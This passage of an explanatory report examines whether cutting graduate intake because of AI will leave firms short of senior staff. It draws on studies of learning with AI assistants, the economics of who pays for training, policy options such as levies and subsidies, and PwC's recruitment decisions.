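Raising retention from 85% to about 88% means cutting the share of staff who leave each year by nearly a quarter, from 15% to 11.6%. The weak job market helps for now, since departures have slowed along with hiring. But people who stay because they can't find another job may leave when hiring picks up.

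Faster promotion would work if juniors were ready after about seven and a half years instead of ten. Diaz, people chief of the IT services company Cognizant, argues in *How AI is changing the nature of entry level work* that AI makes this possible because it gives beginners instant access to expertise that used to take years to build. If she is wrong, a firm that promotes faster will fill its senior posts with less capable people.

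The firm could also hire 205 experienced people from its competitors. That works for one firm, but if every firm in the industry has cut its intake by a third, each such hire leaves a gap at another firm. Other employers also depend on the people who leave the firm. Within ten years, 2,604 people leave with the larger intake and 1,764 with the smaller one, so other employers lose 840 potential recruits with some training, about four times the firm's own loss.

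The shortage also depends on how long the cuts last. If the firm's senior staff have 10 to 19 years' service, a single small intake leaves it about 6% short of senior staff when that intake reaches its tenth year. Ten small intakes in a row leave it 32% short. A company can probably cope with cutting its graduate intake for one year, but it can't cope with a permanent cut.

The fourth variable is how many seniors the firm needs. *AI and Challenges in Workforce Development* (Venables, 2026) describes companies changing from pyramids, with a broad base of junior staff, to diamonds, with a proportionally bigger middle. A diamond has fewer juniors to fill each mid-level job, but it can sustain itself if people spend longer in the middle than at the bottom. For example, a company that hires 100 people a year, keeps 85% of its staff each year and counts the first two years as junior has 185 juniors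 and about 350 people in their third to tenth years.

A smaller intake also gives the firm fewer people to choose from once the junior years have helped show who is good. If it makes 60 people partners from each intake, it picks about one in 11 of the 638, but one in seven of the 433.

### Do beginners learn less when they use AI?

The arithmetic equates ten years of service with ten years' worth of skill. AI speeds up beginners' work, but that doesn't mean they learn faster. Yao cites an experiment in which programmers using GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, finished a task 55.8% faster. In three field experiments at large companies, developers with an AI coding assistant completed more tasks, and the less experienced ones gained the most. To find out what people have learned, researchers have to test them again without the AI.

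*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a study from Anthropic, tested how AI affects learning in 52 programmers who had to use Trio, an unfamiliar code library for running several operations at once. Half of them had a chat assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, which the paper reports as a 17% difference, and was not significantly faster on the tasks. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves, which probably taught them how.

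How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. The seven programmers who asked it only about concepts averaged 65% on the quiz and took 22 minutes. The four who let it write everything averaged 39% and were only two and a half minutes faster. Another four, who kept asking it to find and fix errors, did worst on both measures, averaging 24% and taking 31 minutes. These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the better learners may simply have been more curious.

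The study is also limited as evidence about beginners. The participants were new to Trio, but more than half had been programming for at least seven years, and only four had three years' experience or less. They took the quiz straight after the tasks, so it measured what they had learned within the hour, not what they would know after months of using the library at work.

A trial with patent lawyers is closer to the conditions of a career. In *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026) followed 133 lawyers at 11 US firms for three months and randomly gave some of them an AI drafting assistant. Ninety-one lawyers completed the study, according to Nordqvist (2026) in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*. Independent attorneys, who didn't know which lawyers had AI, rated the AI users' drafts 0.34 standard deviations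 higher than the other lawyers' after 10 days and 0.38 higher after 90. A gain of 0.38 would lift an average lawyer above about 65% of colleagues.

At the end, the lawyers reviewed a patent draft without AI. Senior lawyers who had been using AI scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than those who hadn't. Juniors, defined as lawyers with less than seven years' experience, showed no average gain, although AI had improved their earlier drafts more than the seniors'. Juniors who had used AI were more likely than other juniors to do either well or badly. Autor and colleagues think AI helped some juniors learn faster and took the place of learning for others. In *The economist behind the 'China shock' says AI is a paradoxical 'skill-disequalizer'* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Autor warns young professionals about "the illusion of competence".

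But only 24 juniors took the final test, seven of them in the comparison group, according to a Korean summary of the trial, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026). That is too few to say much about the spread of their scores. Google paid for the trial, supplied the tool and employs six of the seven researchers. The result does not show that AI made juniors worse. If the result is replicated, a firm could have some excellent young lawyers and others whose weaknesses show only when they work alone.

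Other experiments have found that AI can improve people's work without giving them lasting skills. In an experiment with 573 participants, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave consultants at Boston Consulting Group access to ChatGPT for data science tasks outside their expertise (*Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*). Those with ChatGPT did better on all three tasks, but afterwards they were no better at answering technical questions without it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse once it was gone. This is weaker evidence, because they may have been struggling already.

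AI tools can be designed so that using them does not reduce learning. Yao describes an experiment in high-school mathematics in which ordinary access to ChatGPT raised practice grades by 48% but lowered grades on exams taken without AI by 17%. A version that gave hints raised practice grades without lowering exam grades.

Some studies find that people keep what they learned with AI. Yao notes that when a call centre's AI assistant broke down, staff who had been using it still handled chats faster than before they had it. Midwest Frontier AI describes a University of Minnesota trial with about 100 law students, some of whom used AI from the start and others only for final editing. The researchers were testing the fear that students who used AI early would struggle. According to the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, those students did better later, even without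 AI.

The most likely explanation for the mixed results is that people learn while using AI only if they still have to think for themselves. Yao's own study, which followed 10,419 users of the programming site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025, is consistent with this. He couldn't see who used AI, so he looked for likely signs of it, such as solving more problems at the first attempt. For most users, stronger signs of AI use were associated with slightly slower improvement, a difference of about 6% of the average gain. There was no significant link among users who had qualified for elite contests that ban AI. These programmers may use AI differently, or they may have improved anyway.

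Experienced people can lose skills too. A study Yao cites found that after doctors began using AI in colonoscopies, they found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 22.4% of the procedures they did without AI, down from 28.4%. Even if a company protects its juniors' training, its seniors could become less able to check AI's work.

All these experiments are short compared with the decade it takes to become senior. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that controlled studies can measure learning only on a small scale, while companies' records of AI use cover huge numbers of people but don't show what they learn. The paper doesn't claim that current evidence proves AI is eroding learning at scale.

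### What junior developers and their mentors report

Interviews can show how juniors might lose practice at work, but not how common this is. For *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*, Yu and Moon (2026) interviewed eight junior and six senior software engineers in South Korea in March 2026. Most of the seniors said they now used AI for work they would once have given to juniors. One startup founder had let many junior engineers go and noticed "no impact whatsoever". He doubted that a junior could do anything better than a Claude subscription costing 100,000 won a month, but he also called the question of who would become the next senior a serious unsolved problem.

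An engineer at a large company disagreed with the others. He said juniors there still did much the same work and learned much the same things, with AI added. Yu and Moon suggest that formal training programmes may protect juniors at large companies, but they acknowledge one interview can't establish this.

The "juniors" in this study were students or recent graduates who hadn't yet started their careers, so they described learning at university. One had earned the same grade in two similar courses, but felt he had learned much more in the one where AI couldn't do the assignments. He said he at first chose to work through assignments on his own, but gave up because his classmates were getting nearly perfect marks with AI. Employers can't rely on grades to show this difference in learning. The researchers recruited participants through their own networks, so other Korean students may have had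 different experiences.

Bastos and Ribeiro (2026), in *Verification-Conditioned Use*, interviewed 13 interns and junior developers who were already working in Brazil. The participants mostly decided whether to use AI by asking if they could check the answer. One said she used it only for things she already knew how to do. The rule is sensible, but a beginner can check very little, and Bastos and Ribeiro worry that shallow learning with AI makes it harder to develop the judgement the rule depends on. These are self-reports, and people tend to underreport how much they rely on a tool.

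AI can also leave mentors less time to teach. Google Summer of Code pays newcomers to work on open-source software under volunteer mentors, and some later become mentors. Xing, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Mentorship, Interrupted*, read the mentors' mailing list from late 2022 to March 2026 and interviewed 15 mentors and administrators. Mentors found AI useful for introducing newcomers to a project and for a first review of code, but they could no longer tell from a good application whether the applicant was capable. One mentor chose an applicant whose proposal looked fine, then found that the applicant didn't know how to use Git, a basic tool for managing code. Mentors had to spend more time checking work and had less time to teach, and one organisation withdrew from the programme because it couldn't keep up.

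The researchers didn't interview any newcomers, and mentors with bad experiences may be more likely to write to a mailing list. But the problem they describe would also affect a company with a full graduate intake. If managers can't tell what their juniors understand, they will find it harder to teach them and to choose whom to promote.

In economics, research assistants do the junior work of cleaning data, writing code and running first estimates. Wallsten (2026), in *Is AI Replacing Human Research Assistants?*, used AI to read the acknowledgements of 11,718 working papers from the National Bureau of Economic Research. The share thanking a research assistant fell from 40% before ChatGPT to 37% afterwards. This small drop mostly occurred outside the fields where authors disclosed using AI. But papers come out well after the research is done, so any effect of the newest models may not show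 yet.

### Will companies still need the missing seniors?

The WEF and PwC treat judgement as work that will remain human, but AI is improving at some kinds of judgement too. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) used eight problems in AI research to test how well AI models decide which experiment to run next and what to conclude from the result. The model chose the experiments and a separate coding agent carried them out, so that the model's programming skill wouldn't affect its score. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each problem, and their best attempt was the standard for the models to beat.

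The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, so it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same result. The margin of error is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37 times. The model's attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. On this test, the best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

The tasks suited the models in some ways, because each came with a fixed problem and quick, clear scores. Senior people often have to decide which problem is worth solving, and may wait years to find out if they were right. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from two models on four of the tasks, the models' efficiency roughly halved, though the drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks. The models were also worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from luck. None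 of the models' submissions that the researchers checked contained a newly invented component, but neither did the experts' submissions.

Today's graduates may need ten years to become senior. *TasteVal* makes it risky to assume that a particular kind of judgement will still be beyond AI by then, although it doesn't show that AI can run a department.

One reply is that someone has to be accountable. Shen and Tamkin note that when machines take over a task, people remain responsible for the quality of the product and liable for errors. This is a good reason to expect some senior jobs to survive, but there may be fewer than now, because one partner could sign off more work. The amount she can sign off is still limited, because she can't be meaningfully accountable for more work than she can check.

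Someone also has to verify AI's work. Frey argues in Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* that AI's mistakes can sound confident and plausible, so the people who check its work need the knowledge that AI is supposed to replace. Choudhuri (2026) surveyed 331 software developers at Microsoft for *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* and similarly concluded that AI supplies skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work, so developers have to provide the missing judgment. But this describes current systems. AI models already check other models' work, and the need for human checkers will shrink if they become reliable at it.

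Clients may also want a person they can trust. Schwarcz, Das and colleagues (2026) argue in *Thinking Like a Lawyer in the Age of Generative AI* that lawyers, especially junior ones, often struggle to understand AI's answers to complex or unfamiliar questions, which makes it harder for them to advise clients or adapt an argument to a case. A client facing a lawsuit will probably pay for someone who can explain the advice and defend it under questioning, but a much cheaper service may be good enough for routine contracts.

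These replies make it likely that companies will need senior people, but they don't show how many. In the example, the smaller intake is enough if the firm needs about a third fewer seniors. That would happen if AI let each senior handle 50% more work and the amount of work stayed the same. If the work also grew by 50%, the firm would need as many seniors as before and be about 205 short.

Training too few juniors is harder to correct than training too many, because a firm with too many can hire fewer the next year, while a firm with too few may need a decade to make up the shortfall. That is a reason to keep hiring some beginners even if AI will probably be able to do much of the senior work.

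### Is there already a shortage?

No one seems to have measured a shortage of leaders caused by cuts in junior hiring yet. The nearest evidence comes from surveys of employers. ITPro's *Enterprises are cutting back on entry-level roles for AI* reports that 71% of organisations said it was getting harder to recruit and train future leaders because of the loss of entry-level learning pathways. The research company IDC ran the survey for Deel, which sells payroll and hiring services.

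This answer is hard to take at face value, because the leaders employers can't find today would mostly have started work long before ChatGPT. Employers may be right that training has become harder, but that is a concern about future leaders and doesn't measure the current shortage.

Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) argues that today's productivity gains depend mainly on experts who developed their judgement before AI, and may fade when that generation retires. Its companion piece, *Repaying the inheritance*, calls for action before the pipeline of new experts fails, because repairs will cost more once the people who know how to make them have gone. This is a reasonable argument for caution, but it also means that the absence of a shortage of experts today is weak evidence of whether one is coming.

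A shortage should appear first among people with three to five years' experience, well before it affects the most senior jobs. Their pay would rise faster than other people's and companies would take longer to hire them, particularly in occupations exposed to AI. The New York Fed found that adverts for both senior and junior jobs fell in those occupations, which one would not expect if experienced people were already scarce.

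The supply of future specialists could also shrink because fewer people are studying computing. Undergraduate enrolment in US computer and information science programmes fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026, according to National Student Clearinghouse data reported in Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026). Over two years, enrolment in these programmes fell by 18% among undergraduates and 27% among graduate students, although undergraduate enrolment across all subjects rose slightly.

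A fall in the number of graduates won't matter much while employers are hiring fewer of them. If a company cuts its intake by a third and the number of graduates falls by 18%, it still has more applicants per job than before. The fall would become a problem if employers wanted to hire more graduates again. They can double their intake in a year, but a student who starts a degree now will usually graduate in about 2030 and may not be ready for a senior post until 2040.

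## Why companies may train too few people, and who could pay

A company can expect to need senior staff in ten years and still cut its junior intake, because the people it trains may leave for employers who paid nothing towards their skills. The British economist Arthur Pigou argued in 1912 that firms would train too few people for this reason. Fifty years later, Gary Becker replied that workers could pay for the training themselves.

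### Becker's answer

In *Investment in Human Capital*, Becker (1962) distinguished general training from company-specific training. General training makes a worker more productive at other employers too, as when a machinist trained in the army goes to work for an aircraft manufacturer. Company-specific training, such as learning how one organisation works, is of little use elsewhere.

In a competitive labour market, general training raises the wage a worker can get elsewhere by as much as it raises her output. Her employer has to match that wage, so it earns nothing from having trained her and won't bear the cost. Becker concluded that the trainee pays, by accepting a lower wage while she learns:

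trainee's wage = what she could produce if she weren't training − full cost of training

In Becker's theory, if a trainee could produce 50 and training she can use at other companies costs 15, she earns 35. She accepts this because her pay will rise later. Poaching does no harm in this theory because nobody can use her skills without her permission, so she collects the return wherever she works. With company-specific training, Becker expected the company and the worker to share the cost, because both lose if the job ends.

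His example of an employer that broke these rules is the US military, which paid to train pilots and mechanics and then paid them less than civilian employers did. It attracted trainees easily but lost many of them after their training. Well over 90% of US airline pilots had received much of their training in the armed forces.

### Why employers often pay anyway

*Beyond Becker* (Acemoglu and Pischke, 1999) showed that many employers do pay for general training. German apprentices follow a prescribed curriculum and take an outside exam, so most of what they learn is useful to other employers. In 1991 an apprentice cost a German employer nearly 30,000 marks a year and produced work worth about 12,000, a net cost of about 18,000. Excluding part-time trainers, who would have been on the payroll anyway, reduces the net cost to about 6,000. On the most cautious assumptions, the average employer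 made a small profit, but companies with more than 500 employees still lost about 7,500 marks a year on each apprentice.

Companies can gain from training workers because pay doesn't keep up with skill. Changing jobs takes effort, and other employers can't easily tell how good a worker is or what she has learned, so her employer can pay her less than she produces. The employer gains from training her only if that gap grows as she learns. If she produces 10 more than her pay both before and after training, the employer gains nothing. If the gap grows from 10 to 40, the employer can spend up to 30 on her training without losing money.

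This also makes poaching a problem again. A new employer can also pay her less than she produces, so it profits from training it didn't pay for. The first employer has no reason to count that profit when it decides how many people to train. Acemoglu and Pischke conclude that companies will train too few people even if workers can borrow as much as they like. In *Why Do Firms Train?*, they also show that a labour market can settle into either few resignations and a lot of training or many resignations and little training.

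### When routine work loses its value

An invented example shows how AI could change a company's decision to train a junior. She costs the company 70 in wages and supervision during a year of training and does routine work worth 60, so the net cost is 10. Once trained, she creates a surplus of 50, of which her employer gets 30 and she gets 20. She has a 50% chance of staying, so the company expects to gain 15 after the training year. That is more than the net cost of 10, so it trains her. AI then does the same routine work so cheaply that hers is worth only 40.

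| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wages and supervision | 70 | 70 |
| Value of routine work | 60 | 40 |
| Net cost of training | 10 | 30 |
| Employer's expected gain | 15 | 15 |
| Employer's profit or loss | +5 | −15 |
| Total surplus minus net cost | +40 | +20 |

The company now stops training because it would pay the full cost of 30 and expect to get back only 15, although the surplus of 50 still exceeds the cost. If a new employer would also get 30 from her, then on average 15 of the surplus goes to companies that hire her later and 20 goes to her.

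Poaching alone could have had the same effect. If only 30% of trainees stayed, the company would expect to gain 9, so it wouldn't train anyone even at the old cost of 10. But AI makes the problem much harder to fix by retaining trainees, because with routine work worth 40, the company would break even only if every trainee stayed.

Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, calls this the "AI-Becker problem". In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, he points out that law firms could bill clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract reviews, and that this income covered her salary while she learned. If AI reviews the contracts, the firm has to find the money elsewhere.

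Some evidence supports the first step, that employers hire fewer juniors when AI can do their routine work. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) looks at companies that adopted GitHub Copilot earlier because of when their contracts came up for review, so other differences between companies are less likely to explain the result. Adoption cut their quarterly technical hiring by an estimated 29%. The fall was mostly in junior jobs that involve a lot of coding, and the same pattern didn't appear in junior jobs in general or coding jobs in general. Total technical headcount didn't change in the first year.

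Rost and Stephany tested the same idea by asking German managers to imagine a lasting need for extra capacity. A randomly chosen group read that the work was standardised, and the rest read that it required judgement and knowledge of the context. The second group was less willing to use AI instead of hiring a beginner, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale. This is consistent with the example, but the managers were responding to an imaginary case.

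Neither study shows that companies are training too few people. An employer that expects to need fewer senior programmers would also cut junior coding jobs, and that might be the right decision.

### How much does a junior still have to learn?

The example keeps the surplus from training fixed at 50, but AI could also make trained people more valuable. In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo include this effect too. They assume that a junior has no money to pay for training and can't make a binding promise to pay later, so she pays by working for less than the value of what she produces. Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) describes the result as a race between a floor and a ceiling. AI raises the floor by taking over the simple work juniors used to do in return for training, and raises the ceiling by making fully trained people more productive.

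Whether training survives depends on what the economists call the expertise leverage ratio:

expertise leverage ratio = output of a fully trained worker ÷ output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI

If the ratio is above the mathematical constant e, about 2.72, training is certain to be at least as profitable as it was before AI. Suppose a trained lawyer produces 300 and a novice 100, a ratio of 3. If AI improves so much that a novice has to produce 150 to outperform it, and the trained lawyer's output rises only to 360, the ratio drops to 2.4. Training may still be worthwhile, but it is no longer certain to be at least as profitable as before AI. The employer has less knowledge to offer in exchange for cheap work, and the training period gets shorter. Further progress in AI could then end the career path.

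A simplified version of the bargain shows where e comes from. Suppose a junior works unpaid until she is an expert who produces 100 a year, and the interest rate is 10%. The employer wants her to be productive soon, but if it teaches her too much at once, she will leave and sell what she knows. The fastest it can safely teach her is to let her output grow by 10% a year. Because a year's delay also makes output worth 10% less to the employer, every year of training is worth the same to it as the first:

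employer's profit = years of training × output at the start

| Years of training | Output at the start | Employer's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60.7 | 303 |
| 10 | 36.8 | 368 |
| 15 | 22.3 | 335 |

A ten-year plan is best for the employer. AI that can only do work worth less than 36.8 (100 divided by e) makes no difference to this plan. But if AI can do anything worth up to 60.7, the employer has to start the junior at that level. It then gets only five years of cheap work, and its profit drops by almost a fifth.

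The exact threshold depends on these assumptions, and few companies could measure either number in the ratio with much confidence. The model also implies that some of the lost junior years were never needed for learning. Rayo told Kellogg Insight, in an earlier interview about apprenticeships, that the master "is training you slowly on purpose". Cutting those years benefits the junior if someone still hires her.

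### Who learns from whom

Even if junior hiring holds up, the next generation could learn less. In Ide's model, novices acquire the skill of the expert they work beside, and the best experts have more applicants than places. Suppose each expert needs four juniors, and 12 juniors work for the three best experts in a profession. If AI reduces the need to three juniors each, the top three experts take only nine. A fourth, less skilled expert can now afford to hire the other three. All 12 still have jobs and output rises immediately, but those three learn less and later pass on less to their own juniors.

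Ide assumes that novices can't borrow and that wages can't fall below zero. Without those limits, the three juniors could pay the best experts for a place, and the experts would take the value of teaching into account. Under Ide's assumptions, automation can leave society worse off overall if people care enough about future income.

The result reverses if AI saves the best experts enough time. An expert who goes from running one project with four juniors to running two with three each will take on six juniors instead of four. New kinds of work for juniors would also speed up learning. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the pessimistic case better, but acknowledges that the data don't yet track where the displaced juniors go.

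### Could the market solve the problem?

Becker would expect junior pay to fall. In the example, a pay cut of 15 would restore the company's incentive to train, and the junior would still be better off, since she expects to gain 20. But she may not be able to afford the cut, particularly if she has rent or student loans to pay. She also has to trust the employer to train her and not just use her as cheap labour, because a promise of training is hard to write into a contract. Acemoglu and Pischke report that most studies don't find lower wages among workers in training, and that where wages are lower, the difference usually looks too small to cover the cost of the training.

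Even if pay adjusts, there may be fewer experienced people later. In *Immiserizing Automation*, Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026) assume that wages are flexible and everyone can borrow. In their model, when automating junior work saves employers little, it lowers junior pay and raises senior pay by about the same amount. A worker who loses 10 now and gains 10 in twenty years is worse off, so fewer people choose careers that depend on experience, and long-run output falls. If the savings are large, the extra productivity outweighs this effect.

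This outcome complicates the case for government intervention because it is efficient, in the sense that no policy can prevent the fall in output without hurting someone. Today's senior staff, for example, would lose out, because they get the higher senior pay without ever having taken the lower junior pay. So a shortage of experienced people wouldn't by itself prove that companies had trained too few. There would also have to be evidence that something, such as poaching or juniors' inability to borrow, had prevented worthwhile training.

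A more hopeful objection is that AI could make training cheaper by helping juniors learn faster. In a model by Friebel, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations*, a company then permanently needs fewer juniors. If the number of seniors is steady, the people who qualify each year must match the seniors who leave, which gives:

juniors per senior = share of seniors who leave ÷ (share of juniors who stay × share of juniors who qualify)

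If 15% of seniors leave each year, 80% of juniors stay and 10% of juniors qualify, the company needs about 1.9 juniors for each senior. If AI doubles the share who qualify to 20%, the company needs about 0.9, and the smaller intake would not threaten the pipeline. But the experiments on learning with AI give little reason to expect a doubling.

If AI instead makes people more productive without speeding up their learning, Friebel and colleagues find that the ratio of juniors to seniors eventually returns to where it started. Before it does, companies may freeze junior hiring, later run short of seniors, and then hire a surge of juniors to replace them, even though the managers in the model look ahead. People who enter the job market during the freeze become a "lost cohort", while those who enter a few years later benefit from the shortage.

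Finally, large employers may keep enough of their trainees to profit from them. In the German figures, large companies are willing to pay the most. In the example, though, a company that keeps 80% of its trainees expects to gain 24. That would have been more than enough before AI, but it doesn't cover a net cost of 30.

Poaching is a poor explanation for the recent fall in junior hiring, because resignations have slowed, so companies should find it easier to keep the people they train.

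### Who could cover the shortfall

In the example, the company needs another 15 to make training worthwhile. That money could come from the junior, the employers who hire her later, or taxpayers.

**Lower starting pay** makes juniors bear the cost of their training. Apprentices in earlier centuries often paid fees or worked for almost nothing. The main drawback is that it favours people whose families can support them. Legal minimum wages limit how far pay can fall, but they may not discourage training much. Acemoglu and Pischke found no sign that low-paid young workers received less training after US minimum wages rose between 1987 and 1992. Graduate jobs mostly pay well above the minimum, so the result is weak evidence about them.

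**Repayment clauses** make a worker pay something back if she leaves soon after training. If half of all trainees leave, a charge of 30 brings in an average of 15 per trainee. But a leaver gains only 20 from her training, which is less than the charge, so either her new employer pays it or she stays. If the new employer pays, the company that benefits from the training bears the cost. If she stays, the training company gets its return, but she may be stuck in a job that she dislikes or that pays badly.

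Rayo suggests a gentler version, in which trainees agree to work at lower pay for an extended period after they qualify. The US military's fixed terms of enlistment had a similar purpose, but they worked only until the first term ended. Lawmakers have become wary of such contracts. A California law passed in 2025, AB 692, bans most new agreements that make workers repay their employer when they leave, with exceptions for approved apprenticeships and some tuition costs.

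**Industry training levies** charge all employers and return the money to those that train. They fit the poaching problem best because companies that hire trained people can no longer avoid contributing. In the example, the 15 that other employers expect to gain would exactly cover the shortfall. Garicano also suggests voluntary consortiums in which competitors share the cost of training, though a company would do even better by staying out and hiring the people the consortium trains.

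Britain introduced an apprenticeship levy in 2017, at 0.5% of an employer's pay bill above £3 million. The number of people starting apprenticeships in England fell by about a quarter in the first full academic year, although the government had changed other rules at the same time. Employers could also spend the money on courses for existing staff, so a levy doesn't necessarily pay for beginners. In May 2025 the government announced that from January 2026 it would fund master's-level apprenticeships, including accountancy training, mainly for people aged 16 to 21, which excludes most graduates.

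**Apprenticeship subsidies** move the cost of training to taxpayers. In its November 2025 budget, the British government promised to pay the full training costs of apprentices under 25 at small and medium-sized companies. Acemoglu and Pischke warn that if the government can't observe the quality of training, a company may take the money and train exactly as before. Germany deals with this through set curricula, outside exams and inspections. Singapore refunds up to 90% of wage costs when companies provide certified training, according to Silicon Continent. However, certificates also show other employers whom to poach.

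Rayo thinks it is more reasonable to adapt education so that graduates start above the level of work AI can do. Students and taxpayers would then pay for part of what employers used to teach. But if people learn senior judgement mainly on the job, universities can replace only some of that training.

**Hiring credits** pay an employer for each new recruit, whether or not it trains them well. They are simple, but much of the money can go to companies that would have hired anyway. If a credit of 15 per recruit leads a company to hire 100 juniors instead of 90, the government spends 1,500 to create 10 extra jobs, or 150 each. Paying only for hires above last year's number would cost far less, though it would reward companies that had just made deep cuts.

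France has tried something close to this on a large scale. In 2020 it began paying employers up to €8,000 for each apprentice they hired, and the annual number of new apprentices more than doubled between 2019 and 2023. Much of the growth was among students in higher education, many of whom might have found work without the grant. In February 2025 the government cut the payment to €5,000 for companies with fewer than 250 employees and €2,000 for larger ones.

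The companies that gain most from automation could fund the subsidies. *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* describes an economy that can settle at either a high or a low level of learning. Cheaper technology helps an economy at the high level, but it can push one at the low level into a trap where people learn too little. The best policy in that model taxes profits from automation and subsidises, at the same rate, companies' spending on maintaining the range of work managers do. A real tax authority would struggle to tell profits from automation apart from other profits.

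## What employers are doing about junior hiring

PwC's UK firm has decided to pay for some junior training itself by reserving routine work for trainees that AI or cheaper staff abroad could do. It has also been recruiting fewer trainees than before, and a leaked plan for PwC's US firm shows a much deeper cut.

### PwC's own recruitment

In 2025, PwC UK reduced its intake from 1,500 to 1,300. Marco Amitrano, who heads the firm, attributed this mainly to a slowdown in investment, hiring and deal-making, in a LinkedIn post quoted in *PwC's U.K. chief admits he's cutting back entry-level jobs* (Fore, 2025). He also partly blamed AI, writing in The Times that investment in tools and skills was offsetting "more serious disruption" for now, but that this balance might not last.

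A year later, in October 2026, he was more dismissive of AI as a cause, saying he didn't accept the claim that it would reduce the number of young people PwC hires (Harris-Davison, 2026, *PwC chief*). The firm said its latest intake was again about 1,300. In the spring he had told the BBC that he expected graduate recruitment to grow over the next 12 months (*PwC planning to increase the number of graduates it takes on*). Those 12 months aren't over, and in October PwC had not yet settled its numbers for next year.

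PwC UK received 60,000 applications for 2,000 entry-level places in its 2026 intake, with applications up 35% on the year before, according to The Irish Times' *PwC UK applications jump 35% in graduate jobs drought*. The 1,500 and 1,300 figures count entrants to the graduate and school-leaver programmes, according to People Matters' *PwC reduces entry-level recruitment as economy slows and AI reshapes jobs*. If the 2,000 places were all on those programmes, PwC would have left about 700 of them empty despite receiving 30 applications for each place, which is hard to believe. The 2,000 probably includes other openings, such as internships and placements, so it isn't evidence that the intake has grown. The 35% rise is also a poor measure of how many more people want to work at PwC, because AI has made it easier to apply to many employers at once.

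*A Big 4 Firm Is Cutting Back on Entry-Level Hiring* (Shibu, 2025) describes a leaked slideshow in which PwC's annual US hiring of junior associates falls from 3,242 in the year to June 2025 to 2,197 in the 2028 financial year. That is a cut of 32%, compared with 13% in the UK. PwC didn't confirm the numbers, but said it was reducing campus hiring because of "technological change" and low attrition. Management Consulted's *PwC Entry-Level Recruiting To Slow* also cites offshoring.

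Low attrition could explain a substantial part of this. If 15% of a firm's staff leave each year and juniors replace them all, a drop in departures to about 10% reduces the number of juniors it needs by about a third, even without AI. PwC had also laid off 1,500 US employees earlier in 2025 because too few people were leaving. But a plan that runs to 2028 relies on attrition staying low until then, and PwC itself listed technology among the causes. In August 2026 its US chief executive, Paul Griggs, said the firm was hiring fewer junior consultants and accountants and more data scientists, and that he was comfortable with this (Stan, 2026, *PwC is hiring fewer consultants as AI reshapes the job*). Some of the lost openings may therefore go to graduates with different degrees.

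For the UK, Amitrano's explanation is fairly plausible. The Irish Times' *PwC UK revenues slide for first time in more than a decade* (2026) reports a prolonged slump in the firm's Middle East consulting business and a reduction of more than 4,000 staff, almost 12% of the total. That implies roughly 35,000 staff before the cuts, so the figure can't cover the worldwide network, which has 75,000 in the US alone. A firm that was mainly replacing beginners with AI would probably cut its intake faster than the rest of its workforce. PwC UK instead kept its intake level while its total staff shrank. This comparison is weaker if most of the cuts fell in the Middle East, where few British trainees would have worked.

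PwC's global chairman, Mohamed Kande, told the BBC in November 2025 that AI would probably lead to fewer graduate hires in professional services, according to the news site Resultsense (2025). By the following July he was saying that companies embracing AI "are hiring more people" (Hill, 2026, in *PwC Global Chairman Pushes Back On AI Layoff Fears*). Both statements can be true, because a company can hire more people overall but fewer graduates. PwC sells advice on adopting AI, so the second message suits its business better.

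### Why PwC leaves some work to juniors

When PwC UK planned its workforce, it considered having far fewer junior staff, according to Phillippa O'Connor, its chief people officer. It then asked what skills its managers would need in three to five years, and how they would have learned them. O'Connor gave the example of auditing, where accounts may "look black and white to an AI machine" but require judgement, and trainees need practice at recognising this. PwC therefore chose not to automate or offshore some of the routine work.

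O'Connor also said that these skills "are not acquirable" and that a firm has to build them internally. If she is right, PwC can't plan on hiring the missing managers from competitors. The other large accounting firms have also been cutting their graduate intakes, so they may be in the same position.

Keeping the work for juniors doesn't restore its old value, though. In the earlier example of a trainee whose routine work drops in value from 60 to 40, the employer has a net cost of 30 whether or not it uses AI for that work elsewhere. PwC can afford that for some tasks, but competitors that automate the same tasks can charge clients less. O'Connor acknowledged that the firm has been removing "lower-value activities" as the technology improves, so the protected share may well shrink.

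PwC has some ways to recover the money. Top consultancies, including PwC, have frozen starting salaries, which is a pay cut after inflation. Becker would predict this, but with 30 applications for every place, PwC could probably have frozen pay anyway. The Big Four also gain from trainees who leave. Ward-Brennan (2026), in *How AI is forcing the Big Four to rethink graduate training*, explains that the firms expect many trainees to go, and count on some rising to senior jobs at companies that then become clients. Most employers don't have that advantage, and it may be why these firms train so many people. But in the example with AI, half the trainees leave, and the employer breaks even only if each of them brings in 30, as much as each one who stays.

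### What employers say they plan

More than 40% of chief executives surveyed by the consultancy Oliver Wyman planned to cut junior roles, while 94% of human resources leaders in another survey expected AI to create new entry-level roles. Both findings could be accurate, even for the same companies. For example, an accounting firm that replaced 100 audit trainees with 20 juniors who test AI systems would create a new entry-level role but have 80 fewer junior jobs.

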